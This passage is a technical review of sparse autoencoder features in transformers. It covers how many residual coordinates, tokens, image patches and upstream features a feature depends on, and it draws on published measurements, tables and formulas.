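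The encoder's direction affects the firing rate when activations are not centred on zero. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that activation vectors cluster around a dominant mean direction. An encoder that pointed in that direction would have a large weighted sum on almost every token. In each family of dictionaries, the median encoder was between 88 and 93 degrees from the mean direction. Zhang and Wang argue that sparsity forces encoders to be nearly perpendicular to it.

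The angles are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is within 2.5 degrees of perpendicular to any given direction about 95 per cent of the time, so an encoder would usually be nearly perpendicular to the mean without any pressure from training. Even an exact right angle imposes only one equation on the 2,048 weights, which requires positive and negative contributions to balance but doesn't require any weight to be zero.

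### Measurements in trained dictionaries

The best-known measurement of density is of neurons, not of the residual stream. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) repeated part of Bricken and colleagues' work on a one-layer language model with 2,048 neurons in its MLP layer, the block of neurons that follows attention. He squared each feature's decoder weights and called the feature dense if the ten largest squared weights made up less than 35 per cent of the total.

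About 92.1 per cent of the features were dense by this standard. A single neuron dominated another 3.9 per cent, and a group of up to about ten neurons accounted for much of the remaining 4.0 per cent. These figures exclude features active on fewer than one token in 10,000.

A feature can count as dense here even if its weights are spread unevenly. In a random direction over 2,048 neurons, the ten largest weights supply only about 5 per cent of the total, so a feature could be several times as concentrated as that and still be dense. Nanda also found that almost all features had weights with higher kurtosis than random weights, and kurtosis is higher when a few weights are much larger than the rest. Most features therefore involve many neurons but give some of them larger weights.

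Nanda used decoder weights because he expected them to be closer to the direction the model stores the feature in, whereas the encoder must also allow for interference. The median cosine between encoder and decoder was only 0.5, so an encoder doesn't necessarily have the same large weights as its decoder. In the three-coordinate example above, the decoder direction had one non-zero entry and the encoder had three.

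He also suggested two reasons why the measured density might overstate how many neurons matter. The autoencoder may have learned noisy versions of features that are really much sparser. Also, the MLP layer's output matrix compresses 2,048 neurons into a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect downstream. A significant part of each encoder and decoder direction lay in those dimensions.

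The features that Nanda left out show that a feature's rarity may have little to do with which inputs it reads. About 60 per cent of the dictionary's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and 97.5 per cent of these had an encoder direction with a cosine above 0.95 to their common average, so thousands of very rare features were reading almost the same weighted sum of their inputs. On one input, 95 per cent of them were active at once. Their decoder directions varied widely, and Nanda couldn't work out what the shared encoder direction represented. A second autoencoder trained from a different random start had nearly the same encoder direction, so the direction probably reflects something in the language model.

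There seems to be no published count of how many coordinates of the residual stream trained encoders read, though one would be easy to produce from the public weights of collections such as Qwen-Scope. Existing studies measure other properties of encoders. Zhang and Wang found median angles between encoder and decoder directions of 24 to 50 degrees, depending on the family of dictionaries. These angles can't be used to count the coordinates either direction uses, because an angle is the same in every rotated coordinate system. Sun and colleagues measured how much of an encoder direction lies in a subspace related to the model's output tokens.

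Gao and colleagues did find a kind of localisation. In one dictionary, about a quarter of the features projected mostly onto a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and the rest projected mostly onto the other three quarters. The features in the smaller group also tended to be active on fewer distinct vocabulary tokens. But they found these subspaces after changing to a more suitable set of axes, so a feature that lies mostly in the smaller subspace can still have a weight on every original coordinate.

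Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, came close to a direct test by adding penalties on the encoder and decoder weights. An L1 penalty does depend on the axes and could push many weights to zero. They tried it on the MNIST handwritten digits and reported how consistent the features were between training runs, but not how many pixels each one read. In their pictures of encoder weights from a dictionary with no weight penalty, randomly chosen encoders looked like noise, while those that recurred between two training runs showed clean strokes and curves.

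The experiments on the language model Pythia-70M focused on an L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights. A rotation leaves this sum unchanged, so the penalty can't favour directions that use few coordinates. In the dictionary without the penalty, the average magnitude of the cosine between two decoder directions was 0.043, only slightly above the 0.035 for random directions in 512 dimensions. This low overlap is expected if most decoder directions are dense, but it doesn't prove that they are, because sparse directions can also have a low average overlap.

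### Dictionaries limited to a few coordinates

If encoders are dense mainly by default, restricting each feature to fewer coordinates might do little harm. Mendoza-Smith tests this with Expander dictionaries, which assign each feature a random set of coordinates before training. The encoder and decoder share weights, so a feature reads from exactly the coordinates it writes to. The main experiment used layer 3 of Pythia-70M, which has 512 residual coordinates, and dictionaries of 4,096 features with 64 active per token.

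To measure what each dictionary preserved, Mendoza-Smith replaced the layer's activations with their reconstruction and recorded the language model's cross-entropy, its average loss in predicting the next token. The score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{reconstruction}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

The score is 1 if the model predicts as well as it did originally, and 0 if it does no better than when all the layer's activations are set to zero. The original cross-entropy was 3.44, and zeroing the activations raised it to 12.73. Because this range is wide, a high score can still mean a substantial increase in cross-entropy, so the table also lists the cross-entropy for each score.

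| Dictionary | Coordinates per feature | Score | Cross-entropy | Judged coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 512 | 0.947 | 3.93 | 3.59 |
| Pruned from a dense dictionary | 200 | 0.934 | 4.05 | – |
| Random coordinates | 200 | 0.902 | 4.35 | 3.72 |
| Two fixed blocks of coordinates | 200 | 0.829 | 5.03 | – |
| Random coordinates | 7 | 0.817 | 5.14 | 2.83 |

The reconstruction adds about 0.9 to the original cross-entropy with 200 random coordinates and 1.7 with seven, compared with 0.5 for the dense dictionary. Part of the difference may come from the shared weights, since the dense dictionary had a separate encoder.

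Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, rated each feature's coherence, meaning how clearly the 15 passages that activated it most strongly shared a theme. They rated every feature three times, with no indication of which dictionary it came from. Mendoza-Smith spread the sample evenly over rarer and more common features, so that differences in firing rate would not distort the comparison.

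The sample was only 25 features per dictionary, from one layer and one training run. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were 3.21 to 3.96 for the dense dictionary, 3.34 to 4.06 for 200 coordinates and 2.43 to 3.27 for seven. The drop at seven coordinates is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. The slightly higher rating at 200 coordinates could easily be due to chance, and a sample this small would probably miss a true difference much smaller than half a point. The two judges agreed fairly well (rank correlation 0.74), but there were no human ratings to compare them with.

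The pruned dictionary tests whether carefully chosen coordinates work better than random ones. Mendoza-Smith trained a dense dictionary, kept the 200 largest weights of each feature, set the other 312 to zero and trained the remaining weights again. This closed about 70 per cent of the gap in score between the random and dense dictionaries. The pruned dictionary also had a second round of training, so the improvement may come partly from better starting values.

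Successful pruning at this level doesn't show that the dense features were concentrated on a few coordinates. In a random direction over 512 coordinates, the 200 largest weights hold about 86 per cent of the squared length, so keeping only those gives a direction with a cosine of about 0.93 with the original. Keeping only seven weights would be a much harder test, since the seven largest hold only about 11 per cent of it.

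The dictionary with two fixed blocks shows that the arrangement of supports matters as well as their size, because features need different supports to use the space well. Each of its features used one of two sets of 200 coordinates. It scored worse than a dictionary with 50 random coordinates per feature (0.859), and 6.2 per cent of its features were never active on the test data, compared with 0.7 per cent for the dictionary with 200 random coordinates.

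Results on larger models were mixed. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, dictionaries with 102 of the 2,048 coordinates per feature scored 0.919, compared with 0.983 for a dense dictionary. At layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B, whose residual stream is the same size, the sparse dictionaries scored 0.758 and the dense one 0.958. All these dictionaries were trained on only 200,000 tokens, very few by the field's standards, and longer training could change the gaps.

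Some of the loss at small supports comes from the encoder, which reads the features, rather than the decoder, which writes them. Mendoza-Smith kept the trained decoders but replaced the encoder with a search called orthogonal matching pursuit. The search picks the feature that best matches the activation vector, recalculates the values of all the features picked so far, subtracts their contribution and repeats on what is left. With seven coordinates per feature, this raised the score from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama. With 102 coordinates, the gains were only 0.014 and 0.040.

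This fits the account of overlap above. An encoder with seven weights can do little to cancel the contributions of other features, whereas the search removes those contributions explicitly. The search also reduces reconstruction error for dense dictionaries, so the problem isn't unique to small supports, but the larger gains at seven coordinates suggest it is worse there.

A random mask can show that a dictionary works with few weights per feature, but not that the language model's own features involve few coordinates, because the mask fixes the coordinates before training begins. With seven coordinates per feature, the dictionary also learned mostly different features. Judged by the tokens on which they were active, more than 80 per cent had no close counterpart in a dense dictionary, compared with 68 per cent between two dense dictionaries trained from different random starts. The lower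 scores at seven coordinates don't prove that the original features needed more coordinates either, since the mask restricts both reading and writing.

A feature with few weights doesn't necessarily have a small support in the strict sense either, because under TopK its activation also depends on the other features. If each feature reads seven coordinates, each of the 512 coordinates feeds about 56 of the 4,096 features, and any of those could displace a feature that has no weight on that coordinate.

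### Are the coordinates arbitrary?

One could object that counting coordinates in the residual stream is meaningless, because the count is arbitrary if the axes are. A feature's encoder measures how far the activation vector extends in one direction, which is a single number however many coordinates the direction spans.

Comparisons of separately trained models support this objection. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by an essentially random rotation. Estimating this rotation from a single batch of activations makes it possible to use one model's dictionary on another without retraining. According to the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, the transferred dictionary's reconstruction score is negative unless the rotation is applied. The same feature can therefore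 have quite different weights on the coordinates of two equally good models. The experiments covered a model with 104,000 parameters and nine versions of Pythia-70M, so it isn't known whether the result holds for very large models.

But the axes of a trained residual stream are not completely arbitrary. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) later studied such outliers in a 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

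"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" uses kurtosis to test for a privileged basis without picking a threshold. If every feature lies along a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The paper measured a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations, so the large values lined up with the original axes.

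For a vector with *d* entries that average zero, the participation ratio is *d* divided by the kurtosis. In a stream of 2,048 coordinates, a kurtosis of 3 gives a participation ratio of about 683, as expected for a random direction, and a kurtosis of 103 gives about 20.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activation vector before each block, depends slightly on the axes, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that doesn't. Another possible cause was limited numerical precision. They trained two models that rotated the activations every time a layer read from or wrote to the stream, one using the same rotation throughout and the other a different rotation each time. Both performed essentially as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3, so transformers don't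 need special coordinates to work well.

They ruled out other causes and came to suspect Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam adjusts each weight's step size according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Rotating a model before training it with Adam and undoing the rotation afterwards gives a different result from ordinary training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method that multiplies the whole gradient by one step size, gives the same model either way.

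Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. The excess kurtosis of the model's activations rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a variant of Adam that keeps its gradient statistics in a rotated coordinate system. This variant, together with a second change to the model, reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. These results are strong evidence that Adam causes most of the effect. *S2D* (2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that the directions of the outliers carry meaningful information but their extreme size is mainly a by-product of optimisation.

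The outlier coordinates are worth tracking, but their existence doesn't mean that encoders read few coordinates. High kurtosis is a property of the activations, and an activation vector can have a few huge entries while the encoder's weights are spread across all its coordinates. Outliers also make raw weights harder to interpret. If one coordinate varies 20 times as much as the others, a weight of 0.05 on it has as much effect as a weight of 1 on any other.

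Outliers can also disrupt the training of a dictionary. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces many permanently inactive features to coordinates whose average value is large compared with their variation. At the start of training, these shift each feature's weighted sum up or down according to how well its encoder aligns with the mean activation, and some features never become active. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the share of features that were inactive at the start under TopK had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the ratio

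$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Here μ is the vector of coordinate means and σ is the vector of coordinate standard deviations. Rotation doesn't change the length of either vector, so this effect depends on how large the mean is, not on whether it lies along a few axes. Subtracting the mean before training eliminated the inactive features that outliers caused.

It is less clear whether Adam also aligns dictionary features with the axes. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features line up with the outlier coordinates, but they give no figures. Researchers often train the autoencoder with Adam too, which could favour certain axes even though the loss does not. But McCann's result suggests that most features are not aligned. If each feature lay along a few axes in every model, one could match two models largely by reordering their coordinates and flipping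 signs, whereas a random rotation mixes all the coordinates.

So the objection holds for most residual-stream features, apart from their weights on a few dozen unusual coordinates. The number of non-zero weights in an encoder does not show how complex its feature is. An encoder with 2,048 non-zero weights may detect something quite simple, and a feature with only seven could have a weight on every coordinate in an equally good model. The objection is weaker for Nanda's measurements, because neurons do have a privileged basis.

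Other descriptions of what a feature reads don't depend on the axes. For example, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares each encoder direction with the input token embeddings to find the tokens that tend to activate the feature.

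## How many tokens or image patches a dictionary feature responds to

Before the first attention layer, a dictionary feature depends on only one token, even if it uses all 2,048 coordinates of the vector, because the whole vector comes from that token's embedding (plus a code for its position in some models). A standard attention layer then adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it, while the layers of neurons in between process each token's vector separately. The attention weights are never exactly zero, so after one attention layer, a feature at the fiftieth token depends on all 50 tokens by the strict definition. Most of them may have little effect, so researchers have looked for the tokens that make a noticeable difference.

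### Features that a single token can activate

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, tested a public dictionary for layer 8 of the 12-layer language model GPT-2 small. They gave the model each token in its vocabulary separately, preceded only by the marker that begins a text, and recorded which features activated. Single tokens activated 76 per cent of the features. When they used these responses to predict which tokens activate a feature, the prediction matched the feature's top token in 39 per cent of these cases and at least one of its tokens in 66 per cent.

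The other 24 per cent of features need some context. Dooms and Wilhelm also tried the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and a minority of the layer's features responded to none of them. One feature in another of their dictionaries is active only when the current token has appeared earlier in the text, so it can depend on context from far back.

This test shows whether one token is enough to activate a feature, but not whether other tokens also affect it. A feature that activates on "bank" alone might not activate when "river" comes before it.

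Dooms and Wilhelm also compared the model's activation vector for a full text with the vector it computes from only the last few tokens. At every depth of GPT-2 small, the last three tokens generally gave a vector that pointed in a similar direction to the full-text vector. This helps explain why so many features respond to short inputs, but it doesn't show that three tokens are enough for every feature. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the component of one perpendicular to the other is still 31 per cent of its length, and that component could include several features that depend on earlier text.

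Another of their tests comes closer to counting tokens. For each feature, they took the text that activated it most strongly and gave the model longer and longer endings of that text until the feature became active. Short endings were enough for features at layer 5, but features at layer 10 often needed longer ones. This test measures the distance back to the earliest token a feature needs, which can be much larger than the number of tokens it needs. A feature that needs only the current token and one token 20 places earlier would require an ending of 21 tokens.

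They attribute the large share of single-token features to the training data, in which some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. A dictionary reduces its reconstruction error most by representing the common ones well. To change this, they added a table with one learned vector for each vocabulary token *t*:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$$

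The table supplies a basic reconstruction of the current token, which leaves the features free to represent other things. In dictionaries trained this way, fewer than 5 per cent of the features responded strongly to any single token. That figure may not use the same cutoff as the 76 per cent, but when similarly trained dictionaries with and without the table were compared, more features needed endings of at least three tokens in the one with the table. Both used the same encoder and method of imposing sparsity, so the number of tokens a feature needs depends partly on what the dictionary has to reconstruct.

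Responses to isolated tokens are still quite informative. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent describe 100 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. They scored each description on how well it separated new texts that activate the feature from similar texts that don't. Descriptions based on isolated tokens initially scored 72.7 out of 100, and those based on passages of real text scored 82.1. After the agent revised its descriptions, with the option of adding context to its probes, the scores rose to 88.5 and 91.4.

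### Which tokens and how many positions

A feature can activate on only a few tokens and still depend on many input positions, and the reverse is also possible. The table compares four made-up features.

| The feature is active on | Positions it depends on | Can an isolated token activate it? | Share of its activation on 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "recipe" | 1 | Yes | All |
| Any capitalised word | 1 | Yes | Small |
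| "it", if the previous word is "despite" | 2 | No | All |
| Any surname that has already occurred | The current one and all earlier ones | No | Small |

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, measured something like the last column. They wanted to know whether features that are more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text represent reasoning or just words that often accompany it, such as "wait". For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they selected the 100 features with the largest difference between the two kinds of text. For each feature, they then calculated a token-concentration score, the share of its total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens.

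Depending on the configuration, between 30 and 78 per cent of the features scored above 0.5. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the share was 30 per cent on mathematics problems and 73 per cent on general questions, although the 100 selected features were not the same in the two cases.

This score measures how selective a feature is for certain token identities. It doesn't measure how many positions the feature depends on, because it uses only the token on which the feature is active. The "despite" feature in the table would score 1, the same as the "recipe" feature, even though the "despite" feature also depends on the previous word.

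In their second test, token injection, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens that most activated a feature into 64-token passages of ordinary text, for example by putting three of them at the start or adding sequences of two or three tokens. They measured the average rise in the feature's highest activation in each passage, divided by the standard deviation. A feature counted as at least weakly token-driven if at least one insertion method produced a statistically significant rise of 0.2 or more.

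In the 14 main configurations, 45 to 90 per cent of the features met this standard. Only 23 to 66 per cent had a rise of at least 0.8, conventionally a large effect. Using the best result from several insertion methods also makes it easier to find a small effect by chance. Even so, a few tokens were clearly enough to raise the activation of many of these features in text that contained no reasoning.

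The injection test doesn't count positions either. It uses the highest activation anywhere in the passage, so a rise could occur at the inserted token or at later tokens that received information from it through attention. A feature that passes might also need two of the inserted tokens together. A feature that fails may still depend on only a short phrase, since some of the failing features responded to ordinary text containing phrases such as "We are given".

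The two tests can give very different results. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, on the mathematics problems, 90 per cent of the selected features were at least weakly token-driven, but only 32 per cent had a concentration score above 0.5. We would expect this from features that respond to many different tokens, any one of which is enough to activate the feature.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features in GPT-2 small that respond mainly to one word and its variants. They required at least 60 per cent of a feature's 20 strongest activations to fall on that word, and a clear gap between the strongest activation and the next. About 1.35 per cent of the features in layer 0 qualified. The layer 0 dictionary reads the residual stream before any attention, so every feature in it depends on one token and its position number,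 but very few are selective for one word by this strict standard.

### Changing one token at a time

A more direct way to find the positions that matter is to replace each token in turn and see how much the feature's activation falls. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) did this for neurons, using a padding token as the replacement. If $a$ is the original activation and $a_k$ is the activation after replacing token *k*, the importance of that token is

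$$\alpha_k = 1 - \frac{a_k}{a}$$

If replacing a token lowers the activation from 8 to 2, the token's importance is 0.75. We can then count the tokens whose importance is above some threshold, such as 0.1, to get the number of positions that matter for that activation. This count would distinguish the "despite" feature, which has two important tokens, from the "recipe" feature, which has one.

Gao and colleagues used a version of this method on dictionary features to produce short token patterns, in which a wildcard marks any position where a padding token can replace the original. The number of positions without wildcards roughly indicates how many matter. Features were easiest to describe with these patterns in dictionaries with more features in total and fewer active at once. This is some evidence that rarer features depend on simpler token patterns, but Gao and colleagues measured how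 well the patterns predicted feature activity, not how many positions they contained.

Replacing tokens can also reveal when an activation is caused by a token other than the one on which the feature is active. *DePass* (2025) studies this with attribution, which calculates each input token's share of an activation without changing the text. One feature for climate change was active on the words "change" and "environmental", but the earlier word "climate" contributed most of the activation in both places. A list of the tokens on which this feature is active would not show that it depends on an earlier token.

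A feature can also be active across many tokens because of a few words. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active in almost all of a text about pets. Contributions from a hand-picked set of words, including "dog", "pet" and "canine", explained most of the variation in its activation, and over 90 per cent of it when the activation was above 2.

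Replacing one token at a time can also miss tokens that matter to the pet feature. If a text contains both "dog" and "canine" and either is enough to activate the feature, replacing just one may have little effect, so both words will seem unimportant. Replacing groups of tokens, or starting with an empty text and adding tokens back, would find them. The choice of replacement token also matters, because padding in the middle of a sentence is unlike normal text and could change the activation for that reason alone.

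### Image patches

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token. Olshausen and Field found localised patterns by training directly on pixels. In the late layers of a vision transformer, however, attention has mixed information from the whole image into every patch's vector, so a dictionary feature can be active on one patch because of something in a distant part of the image.

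Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied how many image patches a dictionary feature responds to in three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They trained a dictionary on the final layer of each version. Each dictionary had 24,576 or 32,768 features, and an average of 30 were active per patch, so the average feature was active on about 0.1 per cent of patches.

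For their test, Ro and colleagues cropped the same image twice, shifting the second crop down and to the right by one patch. If each crop has a grid of 16 by 16 patches, the two crops share 15 by 15 patches with identical pixels, but each shared patch has a different position in the two grids. The other 31 patches in each crop differ. For each feature, they recorded its activation on the shared patches in both crops and scaled each activation map to add up to 1. They then calculated the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the smallest average distance the activity would have to move to turn one map into the other.

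The Contextual Dependency Score averages this distance over the five images that activate the feature most strongly, and divides it by the diagonal of the shared grid:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\,M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)}{(p-1)\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the two scaled maps for image *m*, and *p* is the number of patches along each side of a crop. If a feature's activity stays on the same part of the image, the score is zero. If it moves three patches across and four down, the distance is 5 patches. With a 16-by-16 grid, the score for that image is then 5/(15√2), or about 0.24.

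Most features had low scores and formed one large peak, with smaller, separate peaks at higher scores. For each model, Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the large peak and the smaller ones, ranging from 0.13 to 0.20. Features above the threshold made up 29 per cent of the dictionary for CLIP B/16, 15 per cent for L/14 and 32 per cent for the version of L/14 that takes larger images. These features responded mainly to a few patches with unusually long activation vectors. Earlier research had found that such patches often lie in plain background areas and hold information about the whole image.

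To see what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted that group's part of the reconstruction from the patch vectors. They then trained linear models on the remainder to classify images, label each part of a scene (segmentation) and estimate depth.

| Model | Features removed | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
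| CLIP B/16 | None | 74.8 | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| | High-scoring | 75.5 | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| | Low-scoring | 64.9 | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| CLIP L/14 | None | 80.8 | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| | High-scoring | 81.3 | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| | Low-scoring | 78.3 | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| CLIP L/14, larger images | None | 80.7 | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| | High-scoring | 82.1 | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| | Low-scoring | 82.9 | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Removing low-scoring features greatly reduced the segmentation score and increased the depth error by 7 to 11 per cent in every model. Removing high-scoring features made little difference to segmentation and slightly improved depth estimation. This fits the idea that low-scoring features hold local detail, but there were two to six times as many of them, so part of the damage could come from removing more of the representation. The depth model also kept CLIP's separate summary vector for the whole image, which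 could have made up for the loss of high-scoring features.

The results for classification were less consistent. Removing low-scoring features reduced accuracy in two models but increased it in the third, and removing high-scoring features increased it slightly in all three. Ro and colleagues suggest that the remaining features may be easier for a linear classifier to use. If so, the removed features could have held useful information even where accuracy rose.

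The features in each dictionary were trained together under the same limit on activity, but where some of them were active depended far more on context than it did for others. However, the score measures how much a feature's activity moves, not how many patches the feature depends on. For example, a feature might be active on a dog only if there is a lead elsewhere in the picture. If both crops contain the lead, the activity stays on the dog and the score is zero, even though the feature depends on two separate regions. The test also changes position codes and surrounding patches together, so it can't show which of them caused the activity to move.

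Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, came closer to measuring which patches a feature depends on. They used attribution to rank patches by their contribution to a feature's activation, then added them to a blank image in that order and recorded how quickly the activation returned. It returned faster than when they added the patches on which the feature was most active. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background, but attribution traced that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature also required a frowning face.

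Han and colleagues manually checked 100 features per layer for cases where a feature's most active patches didn't match the patches that caused the activation. Few features showed this mismatch before layer 9, and all of those were active only on the summary token. At layer 22, about 14 per cent showed it. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements were subjective. Recording how many patches it takes to restore, say, 90 per cent of each feature's activation would give a count comparable across features, and replacing single patches would show which ones are necessary for the activation.

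### Averaging over positions

Researchers can also make a feature respond to many tokens together by training the dictionary on the average of those tokens' vectors. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged over each turn in a conversation. Averaging mostly cancels out details specific to single tokens but keeps anything present throughout the turn, such as its topic or tone. In one hand-picked example, an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged dictionary had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while an ordinary dictionary had active features for digits and arithmetic but none for the error.

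Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested averaging more systematically, using chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They trained dictionaries on single tokens and on averaged chunks from the same text. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active per vector, so the average firing rate was about 0.2 per cent in both cases. They sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary and counted those whose strongest examples shared a meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. The share was 17.2 per cent with single tokens and 34.8 per cent with averaged chunks.

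## How many upstream features and weights a feature depends on

A feature deep in a transformer rarely depends on tokens directly. Earlier layers have combined the tokens into features, so we can also count the upstream features that a later feature depends on. Unlike the number of residual coordinates it depends on, this count doesn't change if we rotate the residual stream. But nearly every upstream feature has at least a tiny effect, so the count depends on which effects we include.

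### Virtual weights and interference

The virtual weights introduced earlier measure these effects. If upstream feature *k* has decoder direction $d_k$ and downstream feature *j* has encoder direction $w_j$, the virtual weight from *k* to *j* is

$$V_{jk} = w_j \cdot d_k$$

This covers only the direct path along the stream. For a path through an attention head, one places the head's matrix between the two directions in the product, so each head adds another set of virtual weights.

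A virtual weight is zero only if the two directions are exactly perpendicular, which almost never happens by chance. By the strict definition, nearly every downstream feature therefore depends on nearly every upstream feature. Researchers use the term "interference weights" for connections that exist only because directions overlap. In the three-coordinate example above, feature 1's encoder had an interference weight of −1.05 on feature 4, even though feature 4 was irrelevant to feature 1.

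Some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose a network only has to pass *n* features from one layer to the next, so that ideally each feature has a virtual weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the others. All these weights pass through a stream with *d* dimensions, so the matrix *V* has rank at most *d*. If a matrix of rank *d* has diagonal entries that add up to *n*, the squares of all its entries must add up to at least *n*²/*d*. When every diagonal entry is 1, the diagonal supplies only *n* of this total, so the average square of the other entries is at least

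$$\frac{n^2/d - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}$$

For 32,768 features in 2,048 dimensions, this gives a typical size of at least 0.021, just below the 0.022 for random directions. Training can influence which pairs of features interfere, but it can't make the average interference much smaller than it would be for random directions.

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the minimum is 0.20. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained networks of this size with the same design as the earlier toy model of superposition. Each feature was active on 2 per cent of inputs. Of the 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 that connect a feature to itself belong to the intended computation. The other 9,900 are interference weights. When they trained two copies from different random starts, the 100 intended weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference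 weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

In that network, the real weights are also easy to recognise by their size, but this is harder in language models. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, the real and interference weights of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, overlap in size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a network to approximate ReLU(*Ax* + *v*), where *A* is a sparse matrix that connects 128 input features to 128 output features. The matrix has eight blocks of 16 features, with about one entry in ten non-zero inside each block. In the target, an output feature therefore depends on an average of 1.6 input features, but the trained network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions. No size threshold separates the trained network's real weights from its interference weights.

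Such cases require a definition of "real" that doesn't rely on size. One option is to imagine training every virtual weight freely, without the narrow stream, and count any difference from the resulting weights as interference. Another is to remove a virtual weight and see whether the loss rises. Olah and colleagues point out that these definitions can give different answers and that both take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model. They also tried substitutes that need less computation, such as a weight's average contribution and how often it contributes anything. These did better at preserving the total benefit to the loss than at finding the real weights. Olah and colleagues reported these results in an informal note and asked readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

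### Few on one input, many over all inputs

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) write one feature's contribution to another on a particular input as the upstream feature's activation, which changes with the input, times the virtual weight, which doesn't. If 64 of 32,768 upstream features are active on a token, at most 64 can contribute there. This limit comes from how rarely the upstream features are active, and a different 64 may be active on another token. For example, a feature for animals might depend on 500 upstream features for different species, only one of which is usually active at a time. It would have a support of 500 but only one contributor on a typical input.

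Rare activity also keeps interference small. Suppose each active upstream feature has the value 1 and an interference weight of about 0.022, positive or negative at random. The contributions of 64 such features typically sum to about √64 × 0.022 ≈ 0.18 in magnitude, which a threshold can remove. If all 32,768 were active, the total would be about 4, enough to hide a real connection of strength 1. A network whose upstream features are rarely active can therefore tolerate thousands of small, useless connections, and training puts little pressure on it to remove them.

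Some connections never matter on ordinary text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, describe earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Those weights belong to the full support but not to the support on the data. In that work, the team traced the model's computation one prompt at a time, largely to avoid interference weights.

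Golimblevskaia and colleagues look for connections that hold on all inputs by keeping only unusually large virtual weights. Between features, they keep a weight only if it is at least three standard deviations from the mean. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 22 weights in a dictionary of 16,384 features would be that far above the mean by chance, so a large weight alone is weak evidence. They therefore also check whether the tokens that a feature's weights point to activate it. Some of the connections they found held only in certain contexts.

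One can instead weight each connection by its average contribution over a dataset. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the resulting weights often differ greatly from the raw virtual weights and are sensitive to the choice of dataset. An upstream count based on these averages therefore depends on the dataset, as a firing rate does.

### Filtering a whole model

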